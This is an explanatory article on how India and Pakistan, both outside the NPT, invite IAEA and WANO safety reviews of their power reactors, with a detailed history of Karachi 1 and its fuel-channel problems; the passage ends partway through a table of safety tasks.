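# Nuclear Safety Reviews in India and Pakistan Outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

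## Where do India and Pakistan stand outside the NPT, and who examines their reactors?

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and run nuclear power stations. Neither has joined the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which almost every other country has either renounced nuclear weapons or, in the case of five recognised nuclear powers, promised not to spread them. Foreigners have no access to either country's weapons programme, but both countries have let outsiders review the safety of their power reactors. Since 1985 Pakistan has invited teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, to judge how safely its engineers run the reactors. India admitted reviewers from other power companies around the turn of the century and its first IAEA safety team in 2012.

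India and Pakistan keep part of their nuclear establishments closed to outsiders, but invite them to review and criticise the rest. How strange this is depends on what the reviewers examine and on what the two governments have and have not agreed to.

### The bargain and the date

The NPT is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire any (Article II) and accept safeguards (Article III), which are accounting and inspection by the IAEA to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, they keep their right to peaceful nuclear energy and have a claim to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge (Article IV). The states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them or help anyone else make them (Article I). All parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards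 disarmament, but without a deadline (Article VI). The treaty came into force in 1970. *Legally bound*, a 2022 IAEA article by Liou, counted 191 parties, including 186 non-nuclear-weapon states.

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by then, but India did not explode a device until 1974. Later tests do not change a state's status, so India and Pakistan could join today only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving up their arsenals and opening all their remaining nuclear work to inspection. A majority of members could not change the date on their own, because Article VIII gives each of the five nuclear-weapon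 states a veto over amendments.

The treaty still affects the two countries through their suppliers. Article III forbids any party to sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for handling it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards, whether or not the buyer has signed the treaty. This condition applies to a country that imports reactors, but not to one that builds its own from its own designs.

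### Why they stayed out

India publicly objected that the treaty was discriminatory. P. N. Haksar, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, set out the case in a top-secret note of April 1968, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968). He complained that the treaty would subject states without nuclear weapons to inspection and exempt the others, while doing nothing about "vertical proliferation", the growth of existing arsenals. He added that it might hamper peaceful nuclear work, and that China, a hostile neighbour that had already tested a bomb, would not sign it. China joined only in 1992. India was among the 21 states that abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the draft by 95 votes to 4 on 12 June 1968.

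IDSA's *NPT@50*, an archival study from a defence think tank in New Delhi, interprets the officials' papers from that April as national interest expressed in idealist terms. M. A. Husain, India's negotiator in the disarmament talks, thought it hard to justify demanding disarmament measures in a treaty about the spread of weapons, but advised continuing to complain about vertical proliferation because the complaint justified not signing. Haksar's instructions support the study's interpretation. He told the delegation to vote for any improvement in the disarmament clauses that gathered support, and then explain that it did not go far enough. "It is safe to predict that they will not", he added of the proposals. He also told the delegation not to mention Pakistan.

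The study goes further and dates the decision to before March 1968, when the Americans and Soviets tabled their joint draft. That date is less certain because it relies on Husain's reference to the government's existing decision not to sign, which comes from a note of 11 April. The note shows only that ministers had decided by then. But there is little doubt that they had, and that no likely redraft would have changed their minds.

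India's public position on the NPT hardly changed for a generation. In May 1995, days after the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, told the upper house of parliament that the treaty was flawed because it made nuclear weapons legitimate for five countries. The Rajya Sabha's record of the debate, *Need of Having a National Consensus for India's Nuclear Policy* (1995), shows that he also described India's nuclear programme as exclusively peaceful, three years before India tested nuclear weapons.

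Pakistan stayed out of the treaty mostly because of India. Gopalrao Patil, a member who spoke in the same debate, said Pakistan had not signed because India had not. As an Indian politician calling for an Indian bomb, Patil was not the best source on Pakistani motives, but Pakistani governments agreed with him on this point. During the 1980s they offered to join the treaty if India joined at the same time, which committed them to little as long as India refused.

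India exploded its first nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Six years earlier, Husain had privately thought the distinction between peaceful and military explosions scientifically untenable. One consequence of the test was that Canada decided in 1976 to end nuclear supplies to Pakistan, although Pakistan had not tested a device. On 11 and 13 May 1998, India carried out a series of what it openly described as weapons tests. Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May.

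### Diversion, accident, theft

An outsider may visit a reactor to find out any of three things, which people often confuse.

Safeguards inspectors check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They compare the operator's records with the fuel on site, and they leave cameras and seals so that nobody can move it unnoticed between visits. This work is continuous and based on binding agreements. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

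In a safety review, invited experts assess how well a plant prevents accidents and prepares for them. The reviewers can make recommendations but cannot enforce them. The IAEA sends an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) to review a working power station. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which power companies formed after the Chernobyl disaster, arranges peer reviews in which staff from other operators examine a plant and report to it in confidence. The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines the national safety regulator instead of a plant.

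A security review examines whether somebody could steal nuclear material or sabotage the plant, and covers protections such as guards, barriers and access control. The IAEA also offers these reviews, by invitation, through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS).

A good answer to one of these questions does not help answer the others. An operator can account for all its plutonium and still neglect the emergency diesel generators, and a reactor that produces plutonium for bombs can be operated very safely. Inviting a safety team therefore does not let anyone verify what a government's reactors are for, and it is not a partial substitute for joining the NPT.

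### What safeguards cover in India and Pakistan

Both countries do accept safeguards, of a limited kind. An NPT member without nuclear weapons concludes a comprehensive agreement. It must declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the IAEA has both the right and the duty to see that safeguards apply to all of it. The older type of agreement, from before the NPT, covers only the facilities, equipment and material that the parties name in it. These item-specific safeguards survive in three countries, India, Israel and Pakistan. (The five recognised nuclear powers have a third arrangement, under which each offers a list of facilities and the IAEA picks from it.)

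On paper, item-specific agreements are stricter than comprehensive ones in one respect. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, the listed items must not be used to further any military purpose, whereas inspectors under a comprehensive agreement look for diversion to nuclear weapons and other explosive devices. But if a state with an item-specific agreement builds a reactor and leaves it off the list, it has broken no agreement, and inspectors have no authority to examine the reactor. A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT would be in breach if it did the same.

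In its annual review for 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states, all of which had comprehensive safeguards agreements and an additional protocol that widens inspectors' access. For India, Israel and Pakistan, its conclusion could cover only the items under safeguards, and it drew no conclusion about anything else.

New reactors come under safeguards one agreement at a time. On 4 March 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a safeguards agreement for Chashma 5, a reactor that Pakistan is building with China. In announcing it, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) described the country's nuclear power operations as "fully safeguarded", a description that applies to power stations and not to Pakistan's military reactors. India's 2006 separation plan divided its facilities into civilian ones open to safeguards and others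 that stay closed.

### Operators, regulators and reactors

Foreign reviewers supplement India's own inspectors. The Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL), a state-owned company, runs the country's power reactors, and the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) regulates their safety. Both have committees that review safety. India's Department of Atomic Energy told parliament in *Functioning of Nuclear Plants* (2025) that each plant must also undergo a full reassessment every ten years, covering ageing, modifications and changes in safety standards, before AERB renews its licence.

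AERB also controls the stages of a reactor's start-up. World Nuclear News' *Start-up milestones for Indian plants* (2026) reports that AERB gave NPCIL permission on 19 November 2026 to bring the eighth reactor at the Rajasthan site towards criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. The reactor reached criticality on 30 November.

The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) owns and operates all of the country's nuclear power stations, and also promotes nuclear technology and trains people in it. A 2001 ordinance established the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority (PNRA) and separated regulation from promotion. PNRA had about 344 professional staff in 2022. These details come from its *National Report for Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2022), written for the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty under which states report on the safety of their power plants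 and question one another's reports. Foreign safety teams cannot grant or refuse a construction licence. PAEC applied to PNRA for the Chashma 5 licence in April 2024 and received it that December.

India's and Pakistan's reactor fleets differ in size and even more in origin. India's consists mainly of pressurised heavy-water reactors (PHWRs), which use natural uranium and are refuelled while running. Indian engineers long ago adapted the design from Canada's CANDU reactor. According to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026), India will have 25 operating reactors with 9,480 MW of capacity once Rajasthan 8 enters commercial service, which NPCIL expects by the end of March 2027. That count excludes Rajasthan 1, a Canadian unit that last ran in 2004.

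Pakistan's six operating reactors all came from China. They are pressurized water reactors fuelled with enriched uranium. Four are CNP-300s at Chashma in Punjab, according to Dawn's *IAEA's board of governors unanimously approves safeguards for Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026). The other two, at Karachi, were the first exports of China's much larger Hualong One, according to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026). Pakistan's foreign ministry puts the combined capacity at 3,530 MW gross. World Nuclear News gives 3,262 MW, presumably after subtracting the power the plants use themselves.

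| Site | Units | Reactor type | Capacity (MW, gross) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **India** | | | |
| Tarapur | 1–2 | Boiling water (American) | 320 |
| Tarapur | 3–4 | PHWR | 1,080 |
| Rajasthan | 2–8 | PHWR (unit 2 is a Canadian CANDU; unit 8 is starting up) | 2,480 |
| Kalpakkam | 1–2 | PHWR | 440 |
| Narora | 1–2 | PHWR | 440 |
| Kakrapar | 1–4 | PHWR | 1,840 |
| Kaiga | 1–4 | PHWR | 880 |
| Kudankulam | 1–2 | Pressurised light water (Russian) | 2,000 |
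| **Pakistan** | | | |
| Chashma | 1–4 | Pressurised light water (Chinese CNP-300) | about 1,340 |
| Karachi | 2–3 | Pressurised light water (Chinese Hualong One) | about 2,200 |

The table omits Karachi 1, although outside review in South Asia began there. The reactor, a small CANDU from Canada, was Pakistan's first nuclear power station. PAEC shut it down permanently in August 2021, after about fifty years of operation.

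The main safety reviews at the two countries' plants, in order of date:

- 1985: an IAEA team reviews Karachi 1.
- 1989: Karachi 1 has a further outside safety review.
- 1994: outside reviewers return to Karachi 1.
- 1999: India announces the opening of Narora to WANO.
- 2004: an IAEA team reviews Chashma 1.
- 2012: India receives its first IAEA safety team, at Rajasthan 3 and 4.
- 2015: an OSART reviews Chashma 1.

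## What happens in an IAEA or WANO safety review, and what does it leave out?

The IAEA sent its first OSART to a power station in August 1983, four years after the Three Mile Island accident. By May 2022 it had completed 213 missions at 119 plants in 37 countries, according to the IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*, a brochure for prospective hosts. France had hosted 34, Pakistan six and India one. WANO has carried out over 1,000 reviews in 35 years, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

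### Arranging an OSART mission

The host government writes to the IAEA 18 to 24 months before a mission and asks for a review of a particular power station. Because the government chooses the plant, it can leave out the one that worries it most.

About a year before the mission, two IAEA staff members spend two to four days at the plant explaining the method and agreeing on the scope with its managers. They choose from 14 areas. Ten are standard at a working plant: leadership, training, operations, maintenance, technical support, learning from past events, radiation protection, chemistry, emergency preparedness and accident management. The other four are for special cases, such as a plant that has not yet started up or one whose owner wants to extend its life. The operator or the regulator normally pays, though the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund can cover missions that its Board has approved.

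The plant's staff then compare their practices with the IAEA's safety standards. At least a month before the visit, they send the team an advance information package, which describes the organisation, its working practices, its safety indicators and the plant's general design.

The team usually consists of two or three IAEA staff and ten to thirteen outside experts, with up to three observers from plants expecting their own missions. The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) set the rules for plant missions. The agency's *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022), which cover missions to operators' head offices, describe the method step by step and bar experts who come from the host country or have a conflict of interest. One senior employee of the host attends the team's meetings, corrects misunderstandings and finds people who can answer questions.

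### Three weeks on site

The mission to Chashma 1 in Pakistan in January 2004 followed a pattern that is still typical. The outside experts came from Canada, South Korea and six European countries, and an observer came from China, which had supplied the reactor. They arrived on a Friday and trained over the weekend. On Monday 12 January they met the plant's managers, and on 28 January they presented their findings at an exit meeting, which PNRA also attended. The next day they repeated the presentation in Islamabad to the chairmen of PAEC and PNRA.

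Between those meetings, reviewers read records, interview staff and watch people work. The IAEA expects them to spend more than half the review period in the plant itself, because a written procedure shows only what the managers intend. Each reviewer works from an outline of questions, most of them tied to paragraphs of the safety standards. One of the IAEA's questions is how the plant holds managers and supervisors accountable for meeting their assigned objectives.

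Every reviewer has a counterpart on the plant's staff, often a senior manager, who checks the facts in the reviewer's notes. The team meets daily to compare notes, and its leader briefs the plant manager each day. The plant's managers should therefore already know the findings by the exit meeting.

To turn notes into a finding, a reviewer groups similar facts and states the problem behind them in one sentence. The reviewer adds how the problem could affect safety and cites the standard that applies. At least one of the facts should concern actual performance, so a gap in the paperwork is not enough. The finding then takes one of these forms, as the IAEA defines them:

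- **Recommendation:** advice on what the plant should improve because it does not adequately meet the safety standards. The wording is "should".
- **Suggestion:** advice on an opportunity to do better that does not arise directly from a failure to meet the standards. The wording is "should consider".
- **Good practice:** a programme, activity or piece of equipment markedly better than reviewers have seen elsewhere, with a proven benefit, that other plants could copy.

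Recommendations and suggestions state what the plant should achieve and leave the method to its managers. According to the IAEA's summary of the 2004 review at Chashma, the team wanted management to write and revise procedures faster in most areas, and listed "the acceptance of low standards and practices" among the weaknesses in the plant's safety culture. If the plant has already found a problem and has a credible plan to fix it, the team can instead record a self-identified issue, which credits the managers for having looked for problems.

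The number of findings is a poor measure of how safe a plant is. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, reports in *OSART missions* that a 2015 mission to the Bruce B station produced 5 recommendations, 12 suggestions and 10 good practices. But under the IAEA's code of conduct for head-office missions, reviewers set the threshold for findings by the most important gaps in the organisation under review, so a strong plant and a weak one could receive similar totals. One of the Bruce B reviewers came from India, which had received its own first team three years earlier.

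### The report and the return visit

Before the exit meeting, the team gives the plant manager its technical notes, which the IAEA treats as restricted. The team leader then writes a shorter official report. The operator and the regulator may comment on the draft, and the IAEA considers their comments before sending the final version to the government. For a 2018 visit to Canada's Pickering station, the IAEA (2018) described such comments as factual and promised the final report within three months.

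At first, only the IAEA, the operator and the regulator can read the report. The IAEA lifts this restriction 90 days after submitting the report, unless the government asks it not to. Many hosts put the full text on their own websites.

About 18 months after the mission, three to five reviewers return for a week, some of them from the original team. They give each recommendation and suggestion one of three main grades:

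- **Resolved:** the plant has dealt with the root cause, beyond the particular examples that the team saw, and has checked that the problem does not recur.
- **Satisfactory progress to date:** the plant has found the root cause and done enough to make the team confident that it will finish within a reasonable time.
- **Insufficient progress to date:** what the plant has done or planned does not give that confidence, or it has done nothing.

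The team can also withdraw a finding that no longer applies. If many findings show insufficient progress (for example, the IAEA says, more than half when there are ten or more findings), the team advises the government to invite another follow-up a year later. The Netherlands agreed to a two-stage follow-up at its operator EPZ. The IAEA looked at technical areas such as maintenance first and left management and safety culture for later.

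The IAEA reports that in 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018, plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 97% of the findings. This is good evidence that hosts take the findings seriously, but weaker evidence that they fixed the problems, because "satisfactory progress" includes temporary or informal fixes and work that a plant has planned and funded but not finished. The figure also omits plants that had no return visit. By May 2022 the IAEA had made 156 follow-up visits for its 213 missions, and two for Pakistan's six. The gap exists partly because follow-ups became standard only in 1989 and some missions were too recent to have had one.

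### How WANO does it

WANO is a non-profit association of all the companies in the world that run nuclear power plants, and it has no direct link to governments. It has a central office in London and works through regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Members commit to hosting reviews and supporting reviews of others, so a WANO team does not need a government's invitation. WANO reviews each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. Before the Fukushima accident, the target was six years. A commission WANO set up in 2011 recommended the shorter interval and the follow-up, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

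On site, a WANO review looks much like an OSART. WANO staff and engineers from other operators study information supplied in advance, watch work, interview people, and check their observations with counterparts. The two organisations sometimes share reviewers. *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (WANO, 2025), an industry working group's guideline for managers of new plants, covers both kinds of review in one procedure and marks a few steps as WANO's alone, including watching a control-room crew handle events on a simulator.

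An OSART measures a plant against the IAEA's safety standards, whereas WANO's reviewers use its own performance objectives and their detailed criteria. WANO, which summarised the objectives for the public in *Performance Objectives* (2023), describes them as "the highest global standards of excellence in nuclear safety and reliability". A plant can therefore meet all its regulator's requirements and still receive criticism. Because the objectives also cover reliability, reviewers may criticise a problem that mainly reduces electricity output.

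WANO reports strengths and "areas for improvement". For a new reactor, the 2025 guideline defines an area for improvement as a significant gap in readiness that harms safety or reliability, or has a high potential to do so. The report goes to the member's senior management. Since Fukushima, WANO has also scored plants from 1 to 5.

WANO's peer review has two variants. A pre-startup review takes place at a new reactor shortly before its operators first load fuel, usually after they have tested the plant's systems at working temperature. Before the first chain reaction, the operator should correct any gap that threatens nuclear safety. The IAEA offers an equivalent, the Pre-OSART, at the government's request, and WANO may narrow its own review if it can read the IAEA's report in time. A corporate peer review examines how decisions at a company's headquarters affect safety at its plants. The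 post-Fukushima commission required WANO to conduct one at every member company by the end of 2017.

Plants prepare heavily for these visits. The 2025 guideline advises managers of a new plant to appoint a preparation team about 18 months ahead, have each department assess itself, and give the managers who will face the reviewers practice challenges. The desired outcome is a review with no safety-significant findings. After this much rehearsal, a good result is weaker evidence of how the plant runs in an ordinary week, though fixing a problem before the visit improves safety as much as fixing it after reviewers find it.

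WANO now also monitors plants between visits. Dalton (2026) reported in *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* that more than 400 reactors were in a new monitoring system by the end of 2025. WANO examines about 60 indicators each quarter, such as whether a plant's maintenance backlog is growing, and uses AI tools trained on its past review reports to predict trends. Staff then discuss the results and decide how much attention a plant needs.

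### Who may read the findings

WANO signs a confidentiality agreement with each member. Outsiders with a legitimate reason to see a report must sign one too, and the agreements cover praise as well as criticism. After Fukushima, WANO's governors debated at length whether to publish reports, and decided to disclose how WANO works but not what its reviews find. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, explained the decision in 2017 in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*. He argued that reviewers can be "far more aggressive and forthright" if nobody else will read their reports, and that staff might hide their weaknesses if reports leaked.

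Prozesky overstated the difference between WANO and the IAEA when he said the IAEA had to publicise its findings. A government can keep an OSART report closed, and WANO's members can share results within its rules, for example with their regulator. Pakistan has made some WANO findings about its plants public.

| | IAEA OSART | WANO peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Who invites the team? | The government, for a plant it names | The operator, as a duty of membership |
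| Who reviews? | IAEA staff and outside experts from several countries | WANO staff and engineers from other operators |
| Against which standard? | IAEA safety standards | WANO performance objectives and criteria |
| Who owns the report? | The IAEA, which submits it to the government | WANO and the member, under their confidentiality agreement |
| Who may publish it? | The IAEA after 90 days unless the government objects; hosts often publish it themselves | WANO does not publish; a member may share results within WANO's rules |
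| What happens if the host ignores it? | A grade of "insufficient progress" and advice to invite another follow-up; the regulator has the report and can act on it | Criticism at the two-year follow-up, closer attention from WANO and pressure from other chief executives |

As the last row of the table shows, neither organisation can fine an operator or shut a reactor on its own. WANO's main sanction is embarrassment in front of peers, because chief executives see how one another's plants perform at a closed general meeting every two years. An OSART review can lead more directly to enforcement because the national regulator receives the report, but only if the regulator is willing and able to use it.

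### Outside the scope

Neither review includes nuclear material accounting, which is absent from the IAEA's 14 areas and from WANO's list for new plants. The standards behind an OSART include a guide to handling fuel safely, and reviewers may ask whether staff move and store spent fuel properly. But they do not trace whether fuel that leaves the plant goes to a store, a reprocessing works or a weapons programme. They also do not need to collect a PHWR's refuelling records, which could help an outsider judge whether its plutonium would suit a bomb. A head-office mission comes closest to the subject, because the company's advance package should include its strategy for managing fresh and spent fuel, but the company writes that package and the reviewers are interested in safety.

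The reviews also exclude physical protection. The IAEA states in its guidelines for head-office missions that "security issues are not in the scope", although reviewers should notice if security measures compromise safety or safety measures compromise security. They could comment on a locked door that delays an operator in an emergency, for example, but not on the strength of the lock. IPPAS missions cover physical protection, using the IAEA's security guidance, including a document on the subject known as INFCIRC/225, according to the Stanley Center (2019), an American policy institute.

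The reviews leave out military sites because nobody invites the reviewers to them. An OSART goes to the power station named in the government's request, and WANO reviews only its members' facilities. WANO admits operators of reprocessing plants as well as power stations, so the exclusion of military sites is not purely technical, but an organisation that makes plutonium for weapons has no obligation to join.

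One omission is the safety of the reactor's design. An OSART is not a design review, and WANO's reviewers read general design information but do not evaluate the design or recommend changes to it (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). A team can therefore conclude that a reactor is run well without judging whether its design is safe. The national regulator is responsible for that judgment.

### Why reviewers need candour

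About fifteen outsiders cannot learn how a power station works in three weeks unless its staff tell them things like which alarm everyone ignores and which procedure nobody follows at night. The reviewers see only what happens during their visit, and they may read some of the documents in translation.

Staff may find it hard to speak openly in review interviews. The interviews are not anonymous, and a supervisor may sit in. Under the IAEA's head-office guidelines, a reviewer also needs permission from the manager they are paired with to interview that manager's subordinates. The IAEA accepts that people may be anxious and guarded. It tells reviewers to explain the purpose of the interview, record no names, and treat the answers as evidence about the organisation rather than the person who gave them.

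The narrow scope of these reviews makes it easier for engineers at Indian and Pakistani plants to discuss problems such as a badly maintained pump. If a reviewer's notes could support an accusation that the operator had diverted plutonium, or show an attacker where security was weak, managers would have good reason to tell their staff to say as little as possible. In a country with a secret weapons programme, they might not let the team in at all. The narrow scope matters more for the IAEA than for WANO, because the IAEA also employs the inspectors who look for diversion.

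It is less clear that candour also requires secrecy about the findings. Prozesky's argument is plausible, but nobody outside WANO can compare its reports with the IAEA's to check whether they are blunter. Canada publishes its OSART reports and still invites teams. The team at Chashma in 2004 described its exchanges with the staff as "very open, professional and productive", though this is a courtesy one might expect from a guest whose host could comment on the report. The IAEA's publication rule also keeps the detailed technical notes restricted even when the report is public. For a state with weapons to hide, the limit on what reviewers examine probably matters more than the limit on what they publish, because a government can tolerate public criticism of a plant's outdated procedures.

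## Why did Pakistan invite reviewers to Karachi after its supplier cut it off?

The IAEA's first safety team reached Karachi 1, then called the Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP), in 1985. By then, Pakistani engineers had been running the reactor for nearly nine years without help from Canada, its supplier.

### A reactor bought whole

Pakistan's interest in a Canadian reactor began when Canada agreed in 1956 to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS. That July, Pakistan's foreign minister argued that his government had to be able to promise its own people something comparable, according to *Nuclear Power Is Not Just Economics*, a history of the Karachi project's origins. Canada needed a second foreign customer and wanted to keep a balance between the two neighbours (Bratt, 1998, *CANDU or CANDON'T*).

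In May 1965 PAEC signed a turnkey contract with Canadian General Electric, which would design, build and start up a 137 MW plant on the coast west of Karachi before handing it over. Pakistan had no part in the design or construction, and nearly all the manufactured equipment came from abroad, according to *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)* (Mian, 2000), a critical study for an independent institute in Islamabad. The reactor achieved its first chain reaction on 1 August 1971. War with India then interrupted the start-up, and about 40% of the staff who had trained in Canada left for the new state of Bangladesh (Siddiqui and Qureshi, 2005, *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*). KANUPP reached full power in October 1972.

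### The cut-off

After India's 1974 explosion, which used plutonium from CIRUS, Canada tightened its terms for both countries. It asked Pakistan to promise not to develop any nuclear explosive, to seek Canadian consent before reprocessing spent fuel, and to accept more safeguards at KANUPP. The talks failed, and on 22 December 1976 Canada announced that under future contracts it would supply only non-nuclear-weapon states that had ratified the NPT or accepted safeguards on their whole nuclear programme. Pakistan, which had started a weapons programme in 1972, would do neither. It lost its supply of fuel, heavy water and spare parts, as well as the designers' advice. Canada also cancelled a C$3.5 million factory that would have let Pakistan make the fuel itself.

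PAEC kept the plant running with the spares it had bought before 1976 and Canadian General Electric's fairly complete documentation. The reactor was idle for most of 1979. In July 1980 PAEC loaded the first fuel made in Pakistan, but Salim, Ahmed and Butt report in *Experience in the Manufacture and Performance of CANDU Fuel for KANUPP* that the core did not consist entirely of Pakistani fuel until August 1990. Official accounts usually date the plant's independence from the 1980 loading.

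Pakistan's production of its own fuel led to a dispute with the IAEA's inspectors. KANUPP had been under safeguards from the start, but in 1981 the IAEA's director general told its Board that he could no longer certify that nobody had diverted spent fuel from the plant, because Pakistan could make and use its own fuel. The IAEA gave its assurance again in early 1983, after Pakistan accepted more surveillance equipment. When the agency's safety reviewers came to KANUPP, the plant's managers had recently been arguing with the agency's inspectors.

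### A poor record and two explanations

In *Karachi Nuclear Power Plant*, Hussain reviewed the plant's first 23 years of operation, up to September 1995, from inside the organisation that ran it. He counted 280 outages, about 12 a year, which he admits was high by Canadian standards. The plant was available to run 55.9% of the time, but because it usually ran below full power, it produced only 28.4% of the electricity it could have generated at full power throughout.

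Hussain mainly blames the outages on the embargo, because staff could not replace parts on schedule and the parts failed in service. He also blames an unstable grid, heavy-water leaks, faulty control computers and seaweed in the cooling-water intake. His percentages work out to 71 outages from equipment faults, 57 from "regulation" (apparently the reactor's control system), 36 from grid disturbances and 22 from human error. The rest fall under vaguer headings such as "forced". The embargo plausibly explains many of the equipment and control faults, but not the grid disturbances.

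Mian puts more of the blame on PAEC's management. Using IAEA statistics to the end of 1997, he gives a lifetime energy availability of 28.6%, the third lowest of any reactor in the world. This is compatible with Hussain's 55.9%, which counts hours rather than energy, and almost matches Hussain's figure for electricity produced. In the same statistics, performance was already falling before the cut-off, from 52.8% in 1974 to 40.5% in 1976, and it never returned to the 1974 level.

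The embargo still looks like a large part of the answer. The lowest-ranked reactor was Rajasthan 1 in India, another early Canadian unit whose supplier had withdrawn. KANUPP also partly caused the grid problem itself. Siddiqui and Qureshi explain that PAEC limited the plant's power because it tripped so often, and each sudden loss of a large unit could destabilise Karachi's small grid.

### The first teams

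OSART missions visited the plant in 1985 and 1989. Hussain writes that both times the reviewers found it conformed to the IAEA's operational standards. He gives no more detail, and he worked for the operator, so he had an interest in a favourable summary. But the verdict is believable if it concerned only how people ran the plant, since well-trained staff can be operating worn-out equipment.

KANUPP was having equipment problems by then. Early in 1989 the plant spilled 40 tonnes of heavy water, almost a third of its stock, and shut down for several months. Heavy water in a reactor becomes radioactive with tritium, which workers can breathe in. Tritium is also used in some nuclear weapons, so the spill worried safeguards officials too, and in 1990 the IAEA introduced new safeguards on the plant's heavy water.

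The third IAEA team had a narrower task than the OSARTs. An Assessment of Safety Significant Events Team (ASSET) traces a particular failure to its causes and looks for lessons that apply more widely. The IAEA had offered the service since 1986. According to Abdul Ghafoor (1996), in *IAEA ASSET service*, the IAEA sent a team to Karachi in 1989 because the fuelling machine failed to lock onto one of the reactor's channels. Abdul Ghafoor, who worked at KANUPP, credits the visit with prompting many of the plant's later safety improvements.

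### Channel G-12

KANUPP's core had 208 horizontal fuel channels. Each contained a metal pressure tube in which hot heavy water flowed under pressure past the fuel. A gas-filled gap separated the pressure tube from a cooler tube around it. Fuelling machines locked onto the ends of a channel and replaced its fuel while the reactor ran. Pressure tubes grow longer as they heat, so one end of each channel rested on bearings that let it slide.

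In 1983 the south end of channel G-12 sat too far in for the machine to lock onto it, and the staff altered the machine so that it could. Four years later, they found that as the reactor warmed from 50°C to 281°C, the ends of the neighbouring channels moved 14 mm but G-12's moved only 4.5 mm. By 1989 a second channel, F-15, had also drawn inwards, and Hussain reports that G-12 was sagging by 49 mm. Ignoring this behaviour would have been unsafe because the reactor loses coolant if a pressure tube bursts.

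The ASSET team concluded that corrosion had locked the sliding ends in place. It advised PAEC to isolate both channels from the main cooling circuit, give them a separate supply, and remove G-12 for laboratory tests. Canadian engineers had experience removing channels, but the plant's staff did not. Pakistan's regulator limited the reactor to about 60% power from 1989 to 1993.

### Canada returns by way of Vienna

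PAEC asked Canada for help. After what Hussain calls "intense negotiations", Canada revised its policy in May 1990. It agreed to help KANUPP operate safely, but only through the IAEA and only with remedies the IAEA had suggested. The rest of the embargo stayed in force.

The CANDU Owners Group (COG) did much of the organising. Three Canadian power companies and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned reactor designer, had formed it in 1984 to share research and experience. Pakistan and India joined its information exchange in mid-1989, each paying $20,000 for part of the year, according to the group's annual reports, reproduced at length in Martin's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan* (2024). KANUPP joined WANO in the same year. In 1991 COG sent PAEC 92 technical reports at its request, compared with 20 for India's nuclear power company.

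PAEC drew up a master list of safety tasks from its own experience and the ASSET team's recommendations. The IAEA approved a four-year technical assistance project, "Safe Operation of KANUPP", to find outside support for these tasks, and later extended it to 1997. A steering committee set up by the IAEA reviewed the scope and priority of the tasks, examined the results and recommended what to do next. In May 1991 COG signed an agreement with PAEC to manage the project, and Canadian organisations such as AECL and New Brunswick Power carried out inspections under contract.

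Under the 1990 policy, Canadian specialists could come to Karachi to help with a problem that an IAEA team had recorded, so PAEC had a practical reason to tell reviewers about problems rather than hide them, apart from any assurance of confidentiality. PAEC also had a reason to present as many of its problems as it could as safety problems, and someone in Ottawa had to decide which ones qualified.

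Removing G-12 was the project's most demanding job. KANUPP's staff took the channel out in late 1993, supervised by an AECL team that had to use special tools, several thousand pounds of pull, and vibration to free the south end. AECL examined the parts at its Chalk River laboratories in Ontario. *Assessment of the Integrity of KANUPP Fuel Channels* (Cheadle, Celovsky and colleagues, 1996) reports that a joint had been leaking heavy water into the gas-filled gap. The water had corroded a bearing away, and the end of the channel had seized in the debris. The ASSET team had therefore been right that the end was stuck and right to ask for the channel's removal, although it had suspected that damp gas or salty sea air had caused the corrosion.

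The engineers inspected eight channels, including G-12, and found no serious defects. They judged the pressure tubes probably fit for at least five more years from 1993, a reasonable inference from a small sample. This judgment depended on keeping the system that detected leaks into the gap in good order, because if a tube cracked, the operators would have about 15 hours to detect the leak and shut the reactor down before the tube ruptured. PAEC's master list showed that the system still needed a review of whether it was adequate.

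### The master list

The list had 22 tasks under five headings: project management, ageing, obsolescence, operational safety and design safety. It went well beyond the fuel channels. Hussain gives the position in 1995, and the following tasks show the range:

| Heading | Task | Position in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Assess the fuel channels | Complete, with Canadian help |
| Ageing | Replace worn fuelling-machine parts | Canada had not accepted this as a safety issue |
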